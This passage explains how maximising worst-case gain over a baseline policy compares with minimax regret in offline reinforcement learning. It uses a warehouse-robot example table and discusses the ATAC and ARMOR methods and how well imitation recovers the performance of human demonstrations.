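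The best worst-case gain is never below zero, because the planner can choose the baseline itself. The baseline's gain is zero in every environment, however large the uncertainty set is and even if the true environment isn't in it. Maximum regret has no comparable bound, and it was infinite for every policy in the bet without limits.

Comparing policies within each environment also cancels the uncertainty that the policies share. Suppose the current policy is worth 8 on a dry floor and 2 on a wet one, and a new policy is worth 9 and 3. The new policy gains 1 on either floor, so the baseline criterion selects it. An operator who instead compares the new policy's lowest value, 3, with the current policy's highest, 8, keeps the current policy.

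The choice of baseline can determine the result. The table below shows the safe and bold policies from the earlier example, plus a selective policy that drives fast only in one well-recorded aisle.

| Policy | Value in 1 | Value in 2 | Worst gain over safe | Worst gain over bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 4 | 4 | 0 | −6 |
| bold | 10 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| selective | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | −5 |

An operator whose robots already drive slowly switches to the selective policy, while one whose robots already drive fast changes nothing, even though both face the same two halls with the same information. Under minimax regret without randomising, both operators would choose the bold policy.

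In any environment, a policy's regret equals the baseline's regret minus the policy's gain over the baseline. Safe's maximum regret is 6, and the selective policy gains at least 0.5 over safe in every environment, so its maximum regret is at most 5.5. The operator learns nothing else about regret from the worst-case gain. If the baseline is far from the best policy, a policy guaranteed only to do no worse than the baseline can be just as far from the best. The government that kept the status quo whatever the foreign trials showed was also maximising its worst-case gain over the status quo.

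Ghavamzadeh and colleagues proved that finding the policy with the highest worst-case gain is NP-hard, so they used an approximation. In 2022, Ching-An Cheng and colleagues applied the idea to offline reinforcement learning with neural networks. Their method, ATAC, takes the policy that produced the recordings as the baseline and searches for the least favourable comparison with it that still fits the data. In their analysis, with enough data, the learned policy does at least as well as the baseline over a wide range of penalty weights. This would help with the tuning problem, since with a badly chosen weight the operator would lose a possible improvement, but the robot would still be no worse than the driver. ARMOR, from 2023, does something similar with a world model, which it alters to make the learned policy perform as badly as possible relative to a reference policy.

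The floor of zero holds only if the robot can carry out the baseline. In the pen task, the human recordings average 88.7 in Ni and colleagues' comparison, while a policy trained to copy them scores 71.0. ARMOR scores 72.8, close to the copy and well below the recordings. The driver with the radio is a harder case, because the robot can't hear the radio and so can't choose the driver's own policy. A copy trained on the log would drive fast on about half of all trips, including some when the aisles are blocked.
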